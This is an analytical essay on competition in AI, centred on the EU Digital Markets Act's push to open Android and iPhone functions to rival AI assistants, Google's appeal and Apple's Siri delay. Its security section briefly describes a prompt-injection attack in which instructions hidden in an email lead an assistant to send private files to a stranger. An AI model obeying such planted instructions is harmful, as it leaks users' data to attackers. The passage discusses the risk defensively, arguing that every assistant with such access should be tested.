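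Some critics go further and argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training the best model is very expensive, but matching most of its performance costs much less, because each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is inversely proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.05. A competitor with a tenth of the computing power would make about 12% more errors. That may be good enough for sorting insurance claims if the price is low. For work where small differences in quality are valuable, such as finding security flaws in software, the leader could still charge much more.

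This answers part of Korinek and Vipra's concern about scale. Large fixed costs limit how many companies can afford to compete at the frontier, but they don't necessarily leave only one. The model covers only full competition and monopoly, so it cannot show how much harm three or four suppliers would do. They might compete hard on price, or each might learn that cutting its price gains little because the others match the cut.

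In comments to Japan's competition authority, ICLE (2024) argues that AI products often compete with products that do not use AI, so an authority that looks only at AI suppliers may overestimate their market power. This is a fair warning about market definition, but it is less reassuring about welfare, because the adoption frontier already accounts for competition from firms that work without AI, and the supplier can still take most of the gain. Competition between AI suppliers protects customers much better than competition from firms without AI.

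According to RealClearBooks' *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at first used investors' money to charge artificially low flat rates and attract customers who would later depend on them. If so, those low prices are weak evidence that AI will stay cheap. But a later increase would not prove market power, because a company selling below cost has to raise its prices eventually, even in a competitive market. Displaced workers could still suffer double harm from such an increase, but stricter antitrust enforcement would not prevent it. To find market power, a regulator would have to compare prices with the cost of supplying AI of the same quality.

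Athey and Scott Morton's claim is about what happens if AI suppliers have market power, so none of this refutes it. Evidence that firms rehire workers when AI becomes more expensive would count against it. The number of suppliers today affects only how urgent the problem is. With several close competitors and usable open-weight models, the losses in the model are less likely to arrive soon, and governments can more safely wait before regulating fees.

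The danger remains, because competition between model developers is not enough if there is a bottleneck elsewhere in the supply chain. A dominant chip designer could raise every developer's costs, and a company that controls phones could keep good assistants from reaching users. Small countries may also have less choice than the global market offers, because not every supplier will adapt its products to their needs.

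Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a country which stops doing certain work may lose skills and organizations that are expensive to rebuild. An insurer can threaten to go back to human clerks while it still has managers who know how to run a claims department. Ten years later those managers may be gone, and the threat would do much less to hold down the price of AI. The country would then depend almost entirely on competition between AI suppliers to keep prices down, and would be badly exposed if most of them left the market.

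## Rival AI assistants on phones and the Digital Markets Act

Competition between AI developers does little for phone users if only one assistant works properly on their phone. Scott Morton argues in her July 2026 Bruegel working paper that Google is causing this on Android, and that the EU already has the law it needs to stop it.

### How the DMA applies to phones

The Commission designated Android, Google Search and several other Google services under the DMA in September 2023, and Google has had to comply since March 2024. Article 6(7), which deals with operating systems, requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the same phone functions its own services use.

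Because that duty is so general, the Commission can spell out what it means for one company in a specification procedure. This takes six months and includes a public consultation on a draft (European Commission, *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, 2026). The outcome is binding, but the procedure cannot end in a fine because it doesn't examine whether the company broke the law, which would take a separate investigation.

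Scott Morton supports the DMA mainly because nobody has to win a case before it applies, whereas an antitrust remedy can take a decade. She also likes that Article 6(7) keeps markets open without dictating product features, picking winners or imposing prices. The point about prices is not quite right, since the article requires free access, which is a price of zero, and Apple objects to that.

Scott Morton notes that most people carry one phone, which almost always runs Apple's or Google's operating system. She argues that if the system's owner withholds important functions from a rival assistant, fewer people will use that assistant, so its developer will learn less from users and fall further behind. Google, meanwhile, can use what it learns to improve Gemini, and can afford to wait longer for a profit. Scott Morton accepts that AI arguably has more strong competitors today than search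 had when Google signed its first exclusive contracts, but she fears that the market could still tip quickly because AI develops so fast.

ChatGPT doesn't fit this argument well, because it gained hundreds of millions of users as a website and an ordinary app, without special access to anyone's phone. But booking a taxi or replying to a message requires far more access to a phone than answering questions does, so her argument is much stronger for assistants that do things on their users' behalf.

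### What an assistant needs from Android

Suppose a friend messages you to ask when your flight lands, and you want an assistant to find the answer and reply. The assistant needs all four kinds of access that Scott Morton describes.

The first is invocation, or calling up the assistant. Holding down Android's home button opens Google's own tools and gives them access to what is on the screen. A rival that you open as an ordinary app cannot read your friend's message this way. Google also reserves for its own use the low-power chip that detects "Hey Google" while the phone is idle.

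The assistant then needs context, in this case the booking in your email. Android has a central store called AppSearch for data from different apps, but only the default assistant can use it. A phone can have only one default assistant, so a rival cannot use AppSearch alongside Gemini.

To send the reply, the assistant has to act inside another app. Android's App Functions let an assistant carry out tasks that an app's developer has made available, such as sending a message, but only Gemini can use them.

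A rival assistant also needs the phone's own resources to work quickly or without an internet connection. Google's Gemini Nano, for example, is a small model that runs on the phone itself. Scott Morton writes that only Google's own products can use the service that hosts it. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), however, describes the preinstalled models as already open to other developers, but with no guarantee that the models will perform as well for them as for Google. The problem may therefore be unequal access more than exclusion.

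Scott Morton expects on-device processing to be the hardest part to regulate, because it depends on the phone as well as the software. An assistant that does most of its processing on the phone will run badly on a cheap handset, even if Google treats every developer equally.

### The comparison with Google search

Scott Morton thinks Google is repeating what it did in search. In August 2024 a US federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through its distribution contracts. Google gave Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches made through its default placement on Apple's devices. Makers of certified Android phones had to preinstall Google Search and put it on the home screen. Other search engines therefore didn't get the queries they needed to improve.

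Google had to pay Apple and others for its position in search, but on Android it can favour Gemini through the design of its own system. A court ban on exclusive contracts would not necessarily change that design.

In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for placement. But he banned exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. His final judgment limited default deals to one year. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

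These remedies came almost five years after the government sued and long after Google had become dominant in search. They came much earlier in the development of AI assistants, so the case may do more for competition between assistants than it did for search. A phone maker can now offer another assistant alongside Gemini without breaking an exclusive contract. However, Google does not have to let that assistant use the home button or AppSearch, and Scott Morton is right that the US has no instrument comparable to Article 6(7).

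Europe's case against Google over Android was also slow. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine* that the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal against the €4.1 billion fine in July 2026, ending eight years of proceedings. The practical delay was somewhat shorter, because Google had to change its contracts soon after the original decision in 2018. But Scott Morton considers the resulting choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine, unhelpful. She concludes that preventing a monopoly costs less and works better than trying to undo one.

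### Apple's agreement with Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next AI models on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton thinks this fee doesn't establish which company is paying the other overall, because Google already pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search. If Google raised that payment by $2 billion, Apple would in effect receive $1 billion to use Gemini, even though Apple would be the customer in the AI contract.

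She wants the Commission to investigate because outsiders cannot see the contract and Google could end up with both main routes to phone users. Early in the paper she calls an investigation necessary, but by the end she says it "may be necessary", depending on how Apple complies with the DMA.

The weaker version is easier to defend because Apple can buy a model from one supplier without keeping other assistants off the iPhone, and it still works with ChatGPT. If Apple gave competing assistants the same access as Siri, the main remaining question would be whether the contract discourages Apple from dealing with other AI developers.

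Scott Morton also argues that Apple cannot avoid Article 6(7) by running Siri on another company's model. Apple still decides which iPhone functions Siri can use, so it has to offer the same functions to others.

### The decision of 16 July 2026

Scott Morton praised the Commission's April draft for Android as "substantive and well-targeted". The final decision keeps most of it but gives Google more time and more control.

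| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Features listed | 13 | 11 |
| Most sensitive features | Google may set eligibility criteria | Google may require certification for five features |
| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Wake words | 1 January 2027, or 1 July 2027 for words the user chooses | 1 August 2027, but 1 August 2028 for several assistants at once |
| Google's progress reports | Public version of every report | Public version of the final report on each feature, others if the Commission asks |

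The number of features fell from 13 to 11 mostly because the European Commission grouped them differently. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, counts 12 of the 13 as still included and lists proactive suggestions as the one that was dropped. But the Commission now covers those suggestions under "context-aware intelligence". It has also moved access to Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, under the heading for actions inside apps.

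Certification is a bigger change. It applies to reading data from other apps, offering suggestions based on what the user is doing, acting inside apps, operating apps through the screen, and changing phone settings. Google must publish its final terms and start taking applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies.

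Wolters Kluwer points out that these are the features a competitor most needs. Some of the conditions are also vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened" against the risks of AI agents, which is difficult for the Commission to check. Google can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. In an earlier decision about iPhones, the Commission said that a gatekeeper should not choose who benefits from Article 6(7).

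Scott Morton accepts that Google may screen assistants for responsible behaviour. But Google's role in certification fits badly with her earlier proposal to keep a dominant company from controlling the connection by itself. An independent appeals body would help only if Google did not appoint it, but the decision lets Google make the appointment.

The later deadlines are also a problem by her own reasoning, because she thinks the market could tip very soon. She particularly values letting several assistants listen for their own wake words, because people could then use one for shopping and another for work. That would weaken the advantage of being the default, but users may not get this feature until August 2028.

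The Commission also replaced some instructions about specific software connections with descriptions of what a competitor must be able to do. Wolters Kluwer warns that this makes compliance harder to test. But a rule about results is less likely to become obsolete when Google redesigns Android. Google must also open any new functions within the 11 features to competitors at the same time as its own services get them.

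On the same day, the Commission told Google how to share anonymised search data with competitors. AI chatbots that offer search are eligible, and sharing must start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The data could help an assistant give better answers, but not carry out tasks on the phone.

### Google's lawsuit and the missing Siri

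On 28 September 2026 Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the Android decision (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Google argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) reports that Google is also challenging the order on search data, which it says could expose people's personal searches. A lawsuit does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so the deadlines still apply unless the court intervenes.

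Apple must comply with Article 6(7), although the Android decision does not bind it. On 8 June 2026 Apple said it would not release its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (Apple, 2026) blames the Commission for rejecting Apple's proposals. According to Quartz (2026), one proposal was to introduce, over 18 months, a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between other assistants and the iPhone's functions.

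The Commission says that Apple simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Its spokesman said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). That is true, but the DMA does require Apple to open the functions that Siri AI uses, which makes a launch more costly in the EU than elsewhere.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks on 30 June but did not end the dispute (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In early October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought Europe would have to wait about five more months for Siri AI at best. He regards the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission, according to Van Genabith (2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

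Scott Morton expects Apple to give in soon because it will not want to lose sales in such a large market. Until then, Europeans with iPhones go without a product that people elsewhere can use. Her argument that the wait is worth it is plausible, but she does not estimate how much they lose by waiting.

### Security, free access and early rules

The most serious objection to her proposal is about security. In its comments on the April draft, Apple (2026) called it a "large-scale security and privacy experiment on European users". For example, an attacker could hide instructions in an email, and an assistant reading it might follow them and send private files to a stranger. Apple argues that a consent screen cannot protect people from this, and that only the operating system can enforce safeguards across the whole phone.

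Scott Morton replies that users are asking for assistants that read their emails and check their bank balances. She adds that Apple has already let Google provide AI to iPhone users and can set standards for other companies. In her view, this "effectively demolishes the privacy argument".

That goes too far, because someone who lets an assistant read their email has agreed to share it with the assistant, not with an attacker who tricks it. We also can't infer much from Apple's arrangement with Google about whether a small, unknown developer would be safe. But her point about standards is convincing. Siri and Gemini can be tricked in the same way, so the risk is a reason to test every assistant with this much access, including the phone maker's own.

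Apple's alternative is for assistants to send their requests to a trusted agent in the operating system, which would check them before acting. This could be safer than direct access, but it would be fair only if Siri had to use the same agent, with the same delays and refusals. If only Apple's competitors had to use it, Apple could slow them down and give security as the reason.

Apple says that free access lets competitors benefit from technology that cost billions of dollars to develop. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly warns that the draft would weaken incentives to innovate across Android and regulate Google like a public utility (ITIF, 2026). Scott Morton answers that open access gives many more companies a reason to invest. That seems likely for assistants, but less so for the phone functions they rely on. Google might put less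 effort into a new Android feature if Gemini could never have it first.

ICLE's general warning against regulating too early also applies here. Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none* describes the April draft as a response to future developments more than to any failure to comply. Scott Morton would not dispute that. If the rule proved unnecessary, Google would have spent engineering time on connections that few people use, and some products might have reached Europe late. She thinks this would do less harm than another monopoly like the one in search. Her view depends on how likely each outcome is, and she does not estimate those probabilities.

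### Predictions that data could test

Scott Morton predicts that opening phones to rival AI assistants will draw AI investment to Europe. She cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that 61% of global funding for AI start-ups went to US companies and 6% to companies in the EU. She expects ambitious founders and their investors to choose Europe if a new assistant can reach Android users there but not in America.

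But companies outside Europe can benefit too. OpenAI in San Francisco can use the same Android functions as a start-up in Paris. The decision may therefore increase investment in assistants for Europeans without bringing much of it to Europe. She also hopes that countries such as Japan and Brazil will adopt similar rules, which would make Europe's rules less unusual. A fair test would be whether Europe's share of funding for assistants rises more after August 2027 than its share of other AI funding.

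It should be easier to test her claim that limited access to Android is what holds competitors back. If she is right, people in the EU should start using other assistants to act inside their apps once the functions open, while Americans mostly stay with Gemini. If use barely changes in the EU, or grows just as fast in the US without similar access, something else was probably the main obstacle. The comparison would work only if Google limited the new access to the EU, and Google might instead decide that running one version of Android worldwide is simpler.

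Scott Morton also suggests that Apple could lose market share in Europe if Android phones offer a choice of good assistants and iPhones do not. One way to test this is to compare iPhone sales in the EU with sales in similar countries where Siri AI is available. A relative fall in the EU would support her suggestion, but it would not show whether buyers left because they missed Siri or because they wanted a competing assistant.
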